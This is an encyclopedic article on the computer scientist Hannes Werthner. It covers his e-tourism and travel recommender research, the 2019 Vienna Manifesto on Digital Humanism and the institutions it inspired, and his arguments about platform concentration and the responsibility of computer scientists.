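# Hannes Werthner and digital humanism

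## Research on online travel and recommender systems before 2019

Hannes Werthner is an Austrian computer scientist and retired professor of e-commerce at TU Wien in Vienna. He spent most of his career studying how people find and buy travel online. Outside that field, he is known for the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, a short statement of principles from a workshop he convened in April 2019. Digital humanism is the view that human values and needs should shape digital technology, rather than requiring people to adapt to it. *A digital humanism view on e-tourism* (Werthner, 2022) also presents it as a call to act, an approach that describes and analyses how technology and people affect each other and, "most importantly, influences" that interaction.

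Werthner calls his discipline informatics, the usual European name for computer science. He takes his definition from the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, for whom informatics covers information processes "in artifacts, society and nature". Under this definition, a booking site's effects on small hotels are as much a part of informatics as the site's code.

Werthner began his studies in 1973–74. His master's thesis, on contradictions in decision tables, filled a large box with punch cards, and he once dropped the box and lost a day repairing the damage, he told Sophie Wiesinger in *TU Wien Should Have a Philosophy Department*. After his doctorate he worked at the Politecnico di Milano in the 1980s. The media theorist Gunther Reisinger writes in *Digital Humanism* (2024) that Werthner later headed the Department of Information Systems at the Vienna University of Economics and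 Business. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Hannes Werthner* gives his dates as dean of TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics as 2016 to 2019. *WebSci'24* (2024), a page from the university's AI centre, CAIML, credits him with founding the Informatics Innovation Center and the Vienna PhD School of Informatics. The school opened in October 2009 with Werthner as director and offered at most 15 scholarships a year, and its compulsory courses were unusual for an Austrian doctorate, he explained in TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna PhD School of Informatics* (2009).

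Werthner's research field was e-tourism, the use of information technology and online commerce in travel. In 1994 he helped organise the first ENTER conference on IT and tourism, in Innsbruck, where one speaker described electronic markets and another foresaw digital agents that would act as copies of their owners. By his own account, the audience's response was "This is absolute nonsense". He later became the first president of the International Federation for IT and Travel & Tourism. At the time hotels had trouble reaching guests except through tour operators, and he told Kwon and Koo (2021), in *TechTalk with Dr. Hannes Werthner*, that he and his colleagues imagined hotels and guests dealing with each other directly.

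### Why travel went online early

Ten years after Innsbruck, the sceptics had been proved wrong. *E-commerce and tourism* (Werthner and Ricci, 2004), a five-page article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, presented travel as the leading business in online sales to consumers. Much of the article explains why travel took the lead before other industries. Werthner's co-author, Francesco Ricci, specialises in recommender systems.

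A holiday combines a flight, a bed and perhaps a museum ticket, from companies that may be unrelated. Most of these companies are tiny. The EU's hotel and restaurant sector had more than 1.3 million firms, the majority with fewer than ten employees. The product is also perishable, since a hotel cannot sell last night's empty bed. Buyers have to decide from a description because they cannot inspect the product first, which is why Werthner and Ricci called travel a "confidence good". All this makes information valuable, and the web can distribute it cheaply.

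Travel also had a head start because airlines had built worldwide reservation networks in the 1960s. Werthner told Kwon and Koo about a more mundane advantage. Unlike most online shops, a hotel doesn't have to deliver anything, because its customers come to it.

Werthner and Ricci traced the long chain of tour operators and agents to the high search costs of a product that nobody can see beforehand. This account does not imply that the web removes the middleman. Buyers online still cannot see the product before they travel, so they need somebody to compare rooms and vouch for them, and that job grows as more rooms are offered.

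In 2003, more than 64 million Americans, 30% of adults, used the internet to look up destinations, prices or schedules, and 42 million of them booked online, 8% more than in 2002. European online travel sales grew by 44% that year to over $14 billion. Werthner put travel at nearly half of all online consumer turnover in the abstract of an earlier paper, *Intelligent Systems in Travel and Tourism* (2003). Because researchers used different variables and methods, Werthner and Ricci called such statistics problematic and relied only on the upward trend they all showed.

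They also listed four ways in which the web creates value for a travel business:

- **Value extraction** cuts costs, for instance when guests check themselves in.
- **Value capture** uses data on customers and sales to forecast demand and adjust prices.
- **Value addition** links products and services into a richer bundle, such as a website combined with advice by phone during the trip.
- **Value creation** relies on network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join, and lets tourists help define services and plan destinations.

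A guest who checks himself in does some of the hotel's work, and a guest whose bookings feed a forecast supplies its data. Only value creation gives the traveller a say. Werthner conceded in 2022 that this had mostly not happened, and that companies and researchers used data from online communities chiefly for better marketing and did little to give users more power.

### How a travel recommender worked

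A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user. In the travel systems that Werthner and Ricci described, travellers first stated their needs and constraints, and the software then ranked suggestions from a database that described every hotel under the same headings. Asking for this information made sense because most people book few holidays, so a travel site has much less past behaviour to learn from than a music or book shop. The suggestions also had to cover places, attractions, beds and flights together, because a good hotel is useful only if the traveller can get there.

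The systems combined several methods. Content-based filtering compares an item's description with what the user wants. Collaborative filtering finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and suggests what they liked. Case-based reasoning adapts a stored example, such as a trip that an earlier customer put together.

Suppose a traveller wants two nights in Innsbruck at no more than €100 a night, with parking. She would also like quiet and a short walk to the old town, and quiet matters twice as much to her. The catalogue holds four imaginary hotels, with scores from 0 to 1:

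| Hotel | Price | Parking | Quiet | Central | Match with her wishes | Score from similar travellers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €85 | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | €95 | yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| C | €120 | yes | 1.0 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| D | €70 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | – | – |

The program first applies her constraints, which rule out C because it costs too much and D because it has no parking. If no hotel had survived, a system with interactive query management would have prompted her to choose a condition to relax. The program then scores the remaining hotels against her stated wishes. Hotel A gets (2 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70 and hotel B gets (2 × 0.4 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.60, so A ranks first on this content-based score. Next, the program looks up travellers whose earlier ratings resemble hers, and they much preferred B. A plain average of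 the content-based and collaborative scores ranks B first. A case-based reasoning system might also find that a previous guest with similar wishes combined hotel B with a cable-car ticket, and offer her the same combination.

The system ranked the noisier hotel first, although she had asked for quiet above all. That may be good advice, since travellers similar to her have stayed there and she has not. But the ranking depends on a weight that a designer chose. Hotel A comes first only if her own wishes count for more than 80% of the total, and the ranked list she sees doesn't show the weights.

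Werthner treated this as a problem of trust. He proposed to Kwon and Koo that a recommender should combine a statistical part, which learns from large datasets and makes the forecast, with a logical part, which gives the customer a reason for it. His group also worked on travellers who cannot say what they want. TU Wien Informatics' *Hannes Werthner* lists a series of papers from 2014 on, written with Julia Neidhardt and others, about inferring tourists' preferences from pictures. Recommender systems have long been used beyond travel, and Neidhardt (2026), in *Beyond Personalization*, counts them among the most widely deployed forms of AI.

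### What the article expected of the market

Werthner and Ricci expected the travel market to become more concentrated while staying open to newcomers. Their examples of concentration were the American sites Expedia, Orbitz and Travelocity (Expedia bought the other two in 2015). They predicted that travel agents would lose control over sales and turn to advice and more complicated trips. Hotels and other suppliers would form alliances and sell more directly, and a region's public tourism offices would take on the new role of combining local offers. They expected these changes to lead to "smart marketplaces that integrate all stakeholders".

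They were right about market concentration. Werthner later cited figures from a study by HOTREC, the European hotel and restaurant association. Online travel agents took 19.7% of the European hotel market in 2013 and 29.2% in 2019. Three companies held over 90% of that segment, and Booking.com alone held 71.2%, or about a fifth of the whole hotel market. HOTREC is an interested party because its members pay these agents' commissions, but the concentration is too great for small measurement errors to change the conclusion.

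The forecast for suppliers was wrong. Direct bookings fell from 57.6% to 47% over the same six years, and destination-run systems were left with 1–2%. The smart marketplace arguably did arrive, since Booking.com brings together a great many hotels and travellers. The 2004 article did not address who would own such a marketplace and write its rules. It is now called a platform, meaning a company-run online service that connects groups of users, such as hotels and travellers, and sets the terms of their exchange.

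Werthner says that he co-founded Tiscover, a Tyrolean booking system. *Destination Management System*, a case history of the company that does not mention him, traces it to a 1991 partnership with the Tyrolean tourist board and dates its move onto the web to 1995. By 2006 it had over 2,000 tourism organisations as customers. Its commission depended on which site the guest booked through. In an example with a commission of 8%, Tiscover kept all of it on bookings through its own portal, split it evenly with a regional tourist board when the guest came through the board's site, and charged nothing when a hotel took the booking on its own Tiscover-built website. This arrangement left some of the power in the region. According to Werthner, Tiscover's owners sold it and it disappeared.

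### From travel to society

Reisinger asked Werthner whether his decades in e-commerce had influenced the digital humanism initiative. Werthner answered with the story of Tiscover. He described himself as "an observer of missed opportunities" in online business, at any rate where Austria was concerned, and said he had also seen European projects fail because of conflicting local, regional and national interests. Such experience, he said, makes one more sensitive to how things grow and last, or fail to.

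This explanation is only partial. Regret that Austria did not build its own Booking.com is an argument for industrial policy, and someone who wanted Austrian platforms could feel it strongly without objecting to platforms themselves. Werthner added that digital humanism is "broader" and that the missed opportunities had widened his view, but he did not explain how they had done so.

Elsewhere in the interview, Werthner said that he set up an international advisory board around 2018, and that the computer scientists in those discussions could see how much they were changing and had "an uneasy feeling about it". He also mentioned a 2018 book on digital humanism by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld. According to the biographical note that CAIML published with his 2024 keynote, he was motivated by observing how computing is changing "the world and us". He told Wiesinger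 that the whole discipline is "now starting to realize that it's changing the world", and that responsibility comes with this. These explanations concern computing in general and don't depend on his research in tourism.

In the publications listed by TU Wien Informatics, Werthner's work on recommender systems overlaps for years with his interest in digital humanism, and his own account names no single event that turned him from one to the other. In 2011 he and four co-authors argued for a "digital domestic right". The PhD school pointed in the same direction, since Calatrava and Werthner (2012), in *Vienna PhD School of Informatics*, listed a "broader disciplinary view" of computer science among its aims. In 2016 he wrote with three others about what universities and computer science could do for refugees, and he was one of eleven authors of a 2018 report with European recommendations on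 automated decision-making. A paper on fairness in location recommendations, with two co-authors, followed in 2019. His other recommender research continued after the manifesto, with papers in 2020 on recommending board games and start-up investments.

In 2022 Werthner listed, "with some self-criticism", what researchers in his old field, e-tourism, had hoped for and what had happened since. The first entry includes the hope from Innsbruck, direct contact between supply and demand, and gives the outcome as "new, even stronger intermediaries".

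## The 2019 workshop, the Vienna Manifesto and the organisation that followed

When Werthner listed those disappointed hopes in 2022, he had been campaigning under the name "digital humanism" for three years. The consulting firm Gartner had used the name before him, in a 2015 report, for the idea that digital business depends more on people than on technology. Julian Nida-Rümelin then used it in lectures, and in 2018 he and Nathalie Weidenfeld published *Digitaler Humanismus*, the book that Werthner mentioned to Reisinger. Werthner adopted the term and translated it into English.

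The book's subtitle describes it as an ethics for the age of AI. Werthner, a computer scientist, said in the same interview, published by Nous Digital, that he understood digital humanism as "reflective computer science", which needs other disciplines to describe, analyse and, "if possible", influence what happens between technology and society. The Vienna Manifesto is more ambitious and calls influence the most important of these three tasks.

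### The workshop of April 2019

TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics organised the first workshop on digital humanism, held in Vienna on 4 and 5 April 2019. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) and the city's department for economic affairs supported it, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. Vitt (2019), in *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, names Werthner, then dean, as the main organiser. TU Wien's *Support the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism!* lists Julia Neidhardt, Peter Knees, Mete Sertkan and Stephanie Wogowitsch as the rest of the local team. Knees and Neidhardt later took over much of the work that grew out of the workshop.

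The organisers complained of monopolies on the web and the use of the internet for surveillance. They took their slogan, "The system is failing", from a 2017 remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. More than 100 people from universities, government, business and civil society came to hear twelve invited speakers. The talks, listed in TU Wien's *Program overview of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, covered subjects ranging from internet law to mobile phones in Africa.

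James Larus, a speaker at the workshop and a dean at the Swiss university EPFL, thought that pleas for restraint and ethics might count for little in a commercial race. The movement has faced this doubt ever since. Werthner's recommendation, according to Vitt, was to get the disciplines talking critically to each other and then to "translate it to politics". This answers Larus's doubt only if politicians listen and are willing to constrain the companies.

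In the last hour of the second day, Werthner and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, led a discussion of what the programme called a "Vienna Declaration". The participants finished the text online over the following weeks. It came out in May as a manifesto.

Vardi also wrote the best-known account of the meeting, the 2019 column *To Serve Humanity* in Communications of the ACM. The same magazine had published Werthner's article on travel fifteen years earlier. Vardi took his title from a 1950 science fiction story in which aliens promise to serve man, and their handbook turns out to be a cookbook. He wrote that technology sometimes seems to "eat" humanity when it should be assisting it.

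He argues that powerful technologies always bring both benefits and harms, and that scientists in other fields learned this before computer scientists did. Chemists learned it from poison gas in the First World War and physicists from the atomic bomb. Biologists acted sooner. In 1975 about 140 biologists, lawyers and physicians met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms.

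Vardi evidently hoped that Vienna would belong in this series, but the comparison with Asilomar is weak. The biologists ran many of the laboratories in question, and hardly any industry depended on the technique yet. By 2019 a few companies already owned the platforms that worried the Vienna participants, and professors had little say in how those companies ran them. Vardi also wrote that the workshop's goal was to raise questions rather than provide answers, though the text it produced contains many answers.

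### The principles and the authors

TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) is two pages long and ends with eleven principles. The first two are that digital technologies should promote democracy and inclusion, and that privacy and freedom of speech are essential to democracy.

Two more deal with regulation and monopoly. The authors want laws, "based on a broad public discourse", that ensure accurate predictions, fairness, accountability and transparency in software. They also want regulators to intervene against tech monopolies, which in their view concentrate market power and stifle innovation. Booking.com's share of European hotel bookings shows why someone from Werthner's field might support such intervention. The first demand is harder to put into law, because its goals can conflict and the authors don't rank them. For example, a bank that adjusts its credit scoring to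 approve two groups at equal rates may predict defaults less accurately.

In its strictest principle, the Vienna Manifesto requires humans to keep making, and answering for, decisions that could affect human rights, with automated systems only supporting them. This is easy to accept for prison sentences or asylum claims but harder to apply to social networks. Deleting a post also affects someone's freedom of speech, and a large network deletes far more posts than its staff could read. Taken literally, the principle would forbid automatic moderation, including most spam filtering. If it is meant only for grave decisions, it needs a threshold, which the manifesto does not provide.

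The remaining six principles are about people like the authors. Computer scientists must work with the social sciences and humanities. Universities have a special responsibility as places of critical thought, and researchers must engage openly with the public and reflect on their methods. Practitioners should accept a share of responsibility for the effects of information technology and understand that "no technology is neutral". The two principles on education call for new curricula that combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences, and for teaching about computing and its effects on society to start as early as possible.

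The manifesto's text has since changed. In the 2019 version, the principle on privacy and free speech included a statement that social media and online platforms "need to be altered" to protect both better. This was the only sentence among the principles that called for changes to a named kind of existing product. It no longer appears in the version on TU Wien's website, *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), though that version is still dated May 2019.

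The manifesto has 32 authors, including every invited speaker:

| Part in the workshop or affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Moderators | Hannes Werthner, Edward A. Lee, Carlo Ghezzi, Hilda Tellioğlu |
| Invited speakers | William Aspray, Marco Aiello, Allison Stanger, Hans Akkermans, Mirjam de Bruijn, Moshe Vardi, Guglielmo Tamburrini, James Larus, Helga Nowotny, Nikolaus Forgó, Geoffrey Parker, Manfred Hauswirth |
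| WWTF | Michael Stampfer, Michael Strassnig |
| Others at TU Wien | Christopher Frauenberger, Magdalena Ortiz, Christos Tsigkanos, Julia Neidhardt, Mete Sertkan, Peter Knees |
| Others elsewhere | Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann, Lynda Hardman, Oliviero Stock, Enrico Nardelli, Peter Reichl, Viola Schiaffonati, Francesco Ricci, Irina Nalis-Neuner |

Werthner's name comes first in the published list, which is not alphabetical. He convened the meeting and helped lead the discussion of the draft, but the text is a collective work, and no single sentence should be attributed to him alone.

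### Lectures, fellowships and research money

The Digital Humanism Initiative, a network at TU Wien, grew out of the workshop. According to TU Wien Informatics, the initiative's first master's lectures took place in 2019, Werthner's last year as dean, and its online lecture series, which has a programme committee, began in 2020. Woltran (2025) told that year's summer school, in *Digital Humanism*, that some 80 lectures were free to watch by September 2025. According to TU Wien's *News, Events, and Highlights*, speakers have included Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

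The summer schools began in September 2022 and have run every year since, with an extra one in Kigali, Rwanda, in July 2025. Werthner has helped teach them but is not their sole leader. Stefan Woltran, a computer scientist at TU Wien, named Werthner on his 2025 summer school slides, along with himself and George Metakides of the Digital Enlightenment Forum, an allied group.

The activity most closely tied to Werthner is a fellowship programme at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna. IWM (2021) announced in October 2021 that it would run the programme with Werthner, using money from the Austrian climate ministry. He is still the programme's curator, according to TU Wien DIGHUM. Edward A. Lee of Berkeley was the first senior fellow, in May 2022 (*Digital Humanism Fellowship Spring 2024*), and Allison Stanger was a fellow later that year. Both had co-written the manifesto, so the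 programme at first supported people who already agreed with the manifesto.

Junior fellowships are open to applicants from any discipline. In the latest round, IWM's *Digital Humanism Fellowship* offered three months in Vienna in autumn 2026, at €3,300 a month for researchers with a doctorate and €2,750 for those still working on one. Fellows pay for their own travel, rent and health insurance from this stipend. The infrastructure ministry now funds the fellowships.

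Larger sums come from WWTF, through calls that are the fund's work and not Werthner's. In 2019 the fund carried out a pilot study for the City of Vienna to find out who in the city might work on digital humanism. According to WWTF, it opened a first call for research projects in 2020 and a second in 2023. In 2022 it also worked with the Vienna Business Agency on a call to bring the principles into the strategies of local companies and research organisations.

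A further call, now under way, offers up to €700,000 for a project, or €750,000 if a partner from the surrounding province of Lower Austria takes a large enough share. WWTF expects to choose the winners at the end of December 2026. Its *ICT26 Digital Humanism / Call Specifications* requires computer scientists to work with researchers from the social sciences or humanities at every critical stage. WWTF particularly encourages proposals on subjects with few researchers in Vienna. Its example is the economics of platforms, which still has few researchers there seven years after the manifesto put tech monopolies near the top of its complaints.

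### What Werthner handed on

Since 2023, Werthner's colleagues have held the formal posts. In May of that year, UNESCO awarded TU Wien a Chair on Digital Humanism, with Knees as holder and Neidhardt as co-holder. In 2024, TU Wien, the University of Vienna and the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU) set up a doctoral college together with WWTF and the city. Its second intake, which started in November 2025, had places for five candidates, according to TU Wien's *Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism*.

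Erich Prem, a researcher who chairs a separate association for digital humanism, runs the annual conference. He also coordinates the European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT), an EU project aimed at companies as well as universities and governments. Werthner led the panel discussion at the manifesto's fifth anniversary in September 2024, and in March 2026 he discussed the movement's history and future with his co-author Enrico Nardelli.

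The biggest of the new institutions is the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna. Its founders, TU Wien, the University of Vienna, WU and the Central European University, presented it on 24 June 2026 with Knees as designated director, and plan to run it for ten years. According to News.at's *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026), it should have 15 to 20 people at full strength and is supposed to raise about €1 million a year in research money at first and €2.5–3 million later. The city, two federal ministries and the universities provide the initial funding. Knees, Prem, three university heads and a city councillor spoke for the project in that report. Werthner does not appear in it, although TU Wien Informatics lists him with Knees in the Austrian broadcaster ORF's coverage the same day.

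Researchers will stay at their own universities, while the center coordinates joint projects, advises politicians and officials, and organises conferences and fellowships. WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026) said the company behind the center would be set up on 1 July and operations would start in autumn. TU Wien Informatics describes the center as "taking shape" and lists its workshops, talks and cultural events only as plans.

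### The 2025 petition

In 2025 the initiative wrote an open letter defending two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of the largest ones. In the letter, it also called for AI regulation. The initiative submitted the letter to the European Parliament as Petition No 0710/2025, and the Parliament's petitions committee heard it on 16 July under an urgency procedure. TU Wien's announcement credits the initiative as a whole, so Werthner's own part is unclear.

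Woltran presented the letter to his students as pushback against a "deregulation tsunami". He also told them that the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote that July, which left American states free to regulate AI, was an immense political help. He may have been right, but the initiative did not cause the vote.

Such a hearing does not commit anyone to act. Four months later, the initiative advertised a lecture by Marc Rotenberg on the latest developments in Brussels, including the postponement of the AI Act and a weakening of the EU's data protection law. Policy was generally moving against what the petitioners wanted. The petition may have slowed this, but nothing the initiative has published shows that it did.

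### Evidence of influence

The initiative's published figures measure its reach. By the manifesto's fifth anniversary, more than 1,000 people had signed it and it had been translated into nine languages, according to TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*. Woltran says the signatories come from 45 countries, which is a wide spread, but their number is modest for five years. The books have done better. In March 2026 *Introduction to Digital Humanism* passed one million downloads and *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* stood at 824,000, according to TU Wien's *History, impact, and future of the Digital Humanism movement*. Both books are free, and download counts don't show how many people read them or did anything differently afterwards.

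Governments have taken up the term. Prem cites the Austrian coalition agreement of 2020, which includes digital humanism as a topic, and the EU's work programme for 2023–24, which called for a project on it. The City of Vienna used the phrase in its economic strategy for 2030. According to APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026), the city's councillor for culture and science says that the center is part of the city's government programme. Some of these commitments came with funding.

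Funding from WWTF and the city is weaker evidence that the manifesto persuaded people than it looks, because both had already supported the workshop. Two WWTF staff members, including its managing director, Michael Stampfer, co-wrote the manifesto, and WWTF acted on it a year later by opening its first call. The coalition agreement and the EU programme are better evidence because they required the consent of people well outside this group.

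The law that most closely matches the manifesto, the EU's data protection regulation, predates it. Since May 2018 the regulation has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. Later EU laws on platforms and AI share several of the manifesto's aims, but so did many other groups and officials at the time. In his 2025 talk, Woltran had every reason to mention any legal success, but his list of achievements includes government programmes and declarations and no law or clause that the initiative changed.

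There are a few leads on products that digital humanism may have changed. In 2024 the initiative announced an award for digital humanism in practice, and in October 2025 EUDHIT held a symposium at which companies presented their success stories. TU Wien's notices of these events name no companies or products. WWTF research funding is unlikely to provide examples soon, because its current rules allow new applications and tools only as a means to answer research questions, not as a project's main output.

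The effect is easiest to demonstrate in teaching. TU Wien set up a master's course after the workshop, and the doctoral college trains a handful of researchers across computing, the social sciences and the humanities. The Gymnasium Stubenbastei, a secondary school in Vienna, offers an elective called "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Humanism", developed jointly with the initiative. These are direct responses to the manifesto's two principles on education. Academics could do this work without anybody's permission, whereas breaking up a monopoly or redesigning a platform depends on regulators and companies.

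Some members of the movement are now trying to make its principles measurable. At the June 2026 conference, IEEE Europe, part of the international engineers' association, contributed to a workshop on a set of indicators from EUDHIT for this purpose. The workshop's title, "Designing Indicators for Digital Humanism", suggests that the indicators were still being developed.

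## Werthner's arguments about the web, platforms and responsibility

The Vienna Manifesto lists principles but hardly argues for them. Werthner gave his reasons later, in essays and books published between 2021 and 2025. The first was *From absolute nonsense to the world's operating system* (Werthner, 2021), whose title recalls the audience's verdict in Innsbruck. It proposes comparing what information technology has done with what people once expected of it.

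*Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Prem and colleagues, 2022), a collection of short essays, appeared a year later. Werthner wrote one chapter alone, on Europe's digital sovereignty, and another with Julia Neidhardt and Stefan Woltran. The joint chapter, *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated* (Neidhardt, Werthner and Woltran, 2022), is more useful because it explains why several of the movement's demands are harder to meet than they look. The three mention that their debate was sometimes controversial, so Werthner may not hold every view in the chapter.

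*Digital Humanism: The Time Is Now* (2023), a five-page article in the magazine *Computer*, deals mainly with the initiatives that followed the manifesto. Werthner wrote it with Allison Stanger, Viola Schiaffonati, Peter Knees, Lynda Hardman and Carlo Ghezzi, who had all co-written the manifesto with him. The best source for his own position is "Digital Transformation, Digital Humanism: What Needs to Be Done", his chapter in the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024).

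His 2025 book, *Digital Humanism: On Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence*, covers many of the same topics. The German edition, *Digitaler Humanismus*, has chapters on the web, platforms and the manifesto. Another chapter reuses the title "It is simple, it is complicated" and includes a part on regulation. The longest chapter, on AI, comes before all of these.

Werthner wrote about travel in *Communications of the ACM* in 2004, but he did not make this case there. As of November 2025, the bibliography dblp lists only one later article of his in the magazine, *Universities and Computer Science in the European Crisis of Refugees* (October 2016), written with Kathrin Conrad, Nysret Musliu and Reinhard Pichler. It discusses how universities can promote tolerance as well as education. A video published with it presented Welcome.TU.code, a refugee project that TU Wien says Werthner co-initiated.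 So three years before the manifesto, he already thought that a computer science faculty had duties to people outside it.

### How an open web became a few platforms

Werthner's account starts in the American counterculture. In his 2024 chapter he describes an early online world of newsgroups and bulletin boards, where people shared information freely and no company was in charge. According to Woltran's 2025 summer school slides, which also credit Werthner, this free sharing produced a huge amount of information, and search engines arose to help people navigate it.

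Advertising paid for the search engines. Werthner compares this with newspapers, though a website can also tailor what it shows to each reader. Income depends on clicks, so companies optimise for clicks, and he says negative emotions generate more clicks. Advertisers also pay for data about users. The user is customer, product and producer at once, which Werthner calls "nearly an economic perpetuum mobile".

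Network effects favour companies that are already large. Buyers and sellers each go where the other group already is, which saves them the effort of looking elsewhere. In his teaching slides, *Digital Humanism Introduction*, Werthner put the big companies' shares of several markets at 50–90%. He added that these companies buy others, though not always to use their innovations, and compete with universities in research.

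The last step is dependence. Once everybody uses a service, it works like a public utility, though a private company still sets its rules. Werthner's example is the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. European governments wanted them, but Apple and Google, which run the app stores, decided how the apps would work. He expected AI to concentrate power further, because few organisations can afford to train a very large system.

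Most of this is a fair summary of a familiar history, but one comparison is misleading. Werthner likens the web's fate to the tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of how people with free access to a shared resource destroy it, as herders do when they graze too many animals on a pasture. But reading a web page doesn't use it up. Werthner describes something closer to enclosure, where a landowner fences off the pasture and charges for entry. He himself speaks of "privatization" when companies take over public data. The distinction matters for the remedy, because limiting each herder's animals saves an overgrazed pasture but doesn't reopen an enclosed one.

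### The same mechanisms, twenty years apart

Much of this account was already in the 2004 article on travel, with a more cheerful reading:

| Mechanism | 2004 article | 2024 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Customers do part of the work | Cuts a company's costs, as when guests check themselves in | Unpaid work that companies have passed on to users |
| Companies use customers' data | Improves forecasts and prices | Surveillance, and private ownership of public data |
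| Network effects | Let tourists help define services | Leave a few winners in control |
| New companies enter | Keeps a concentrated market open | Produced today's dominant platforms |

In 2004 Werthner and Ricci asked how the web creates value for a travel business, and twenty years later Werthner was asking who holds the power. He and Ricci had foreseen concentration, but they missed that network effects tend to leave a "smart marketplace" with a single owner.

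They were also right that the market would stay open to newcomers. Facebook started in the year of their article and Airbnb four years later. But this openness helped less than one might have hoped. Werthner now describes a continuing movement between disorder, as new companies appear, and order, as a few of them take over.

He also became more critical of recommender systems. In 2024 he wrote that what he sees, gets and does on the web "is defined by the distance measure of a recommender's similarity matrix". Such a matrix records how alike users or items are, and the software bases its suggestions on that similarity. This is a reasonable description of what people see in a social media feed, though hardly of everything they do. It fits the travel systems of 2004 much less well, because the traveller's own conditions came first in those systems.

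### The case for responsibility

Werthner has not set out his case for responsibility as a formal argument. His texts support this reconstruction:

1. People and companies can no longer avoid digital systems without losing access to much of public life.
2. Human choices produced these systems, and people can change them.
3. Those who build the systems share responsibility for their effects.
4. Computer scientists cannot repair the harm alone and need other disciplines.
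5. Good conduct by individuals is not enough, so the remedy also has to be political.

### Can people opt out?

In *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, his slides for the 2022 summer school, Werthner calls the digital world a public space in which participation is "(almost) mandatory". His best evidence is the pandemic, when, he argues, work, school and most personal contact would nearly have stopped without information technology.

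Werthner cites figures showing that about 68% of the world's population had internet access in 2023, and less than half of Africa's. These figures are consistent with his claim, since people without access are the ones who get left out. The claim is more open to the objection that "the digital world" covers very different things. Someone can close an Instagram account without losing much, while a small hotel that leaves Booking.com may lose a large share of its guests. Werthner's claim is convincing for app stores, cloud services and dominant marketplaces, but weaker for many of the social networks he also complains about.

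### Is anybody in control?

Werthner likes to say that technology is not God-given. He told Reisinger that the internet's designers decentralised it because they aimed for fault tolerance rather than efficiency. Designers with other aims would have built a different network. The 2025 book evidently makes the same argument. In an endorsement on Schweitzer Online, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, praises it for showing that political and institutional choices shape digitalisation.

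Edward Lee, who co-wrote the manifesto, disputes this idea in the opening chapter of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. He argues against "digital creationism", his name for the belief that engineers design technology from the top down. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boatbuilders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, while bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks software develops in the same way. Engineers introduce variations, and users and existing tools determine which of them survive. He therefore rejects the question of whether humans are losing control, since he thinks they never had it.

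Werthner accepts a good deal of this. He often speaks of the "co-evolution" of people and technology, a term Lee also uses. But he replies, in the essay with Neidhardt and Woltran and again in 2024, that this evolution does not run by itself, because unequal economic and social power governs it. In Lee's image, a few companies now own a good part of the sea. The reply is strong, but it concedes that an engineer with good intentions cannot bring about change alone, even though change remains possible.

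Lee doesn't despair either. He thinks laws and incentives can nudge the process, and that educating the public may work as well as regulating producers. Werthner has since co-edited *Digitalisierung und wir* (Eichinger, Knees and Werthner, 2024), a twelve-chapter textbook for upper secondary schools and adult education.

Another difficulty is that the manifesto calls on people to shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans", as if humans and technology could be separated. Someone who learned to write on a keyboard and finds her way by phone has no purely human self that technology hasn't shaped. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, and Werthner's colleague Erich Prem both discussed this problem in 2024.

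Werthner's own talk of co-evolution undermines the slogan. In *e-Tourism* (Werthner, 2022), a handbook chapter, he wrote that it is increasingly hard to tell the physical from the virtual. The best reply, which he does not spell out, is that only people can answer for technology, however deeply it shapes them. He comes close when he bases humanism on each person's responsibility for his or her actions and beliefs. This reply saves the case for responsibility but not the slogan, because people can influence how technology shapes them but can't stop it from doing so.

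### Who exactly is responsible?

Werthner takes from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that scientists are responsible for the effects of their work. He adds a reason that applies especially to software. Programmers are far from the people their programs affect, in time and place, and this distance makes the effects easy to ignore. Here he draws on a 2023 paper by Peterson, Ferreira and Vardi, who call such remote influence "abstracted power". He thinks universities have a further duty because the public pays for them, and he told Reisinger that they are the place "to boldly contradict".

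If everybody shares responsibility, however, nobody in particular may have to answer for anything. Werthner's wording is open to this objection. "It depends on us", he said in the same interview, "whoever the 'us' is", and he explained that he saw few others taking action. This is an honest motive for a professor, but it doesn't specify who has to do what. Lee spreads the blame further, to Facebook's users, whom he considers partly responsible for distorted elections.

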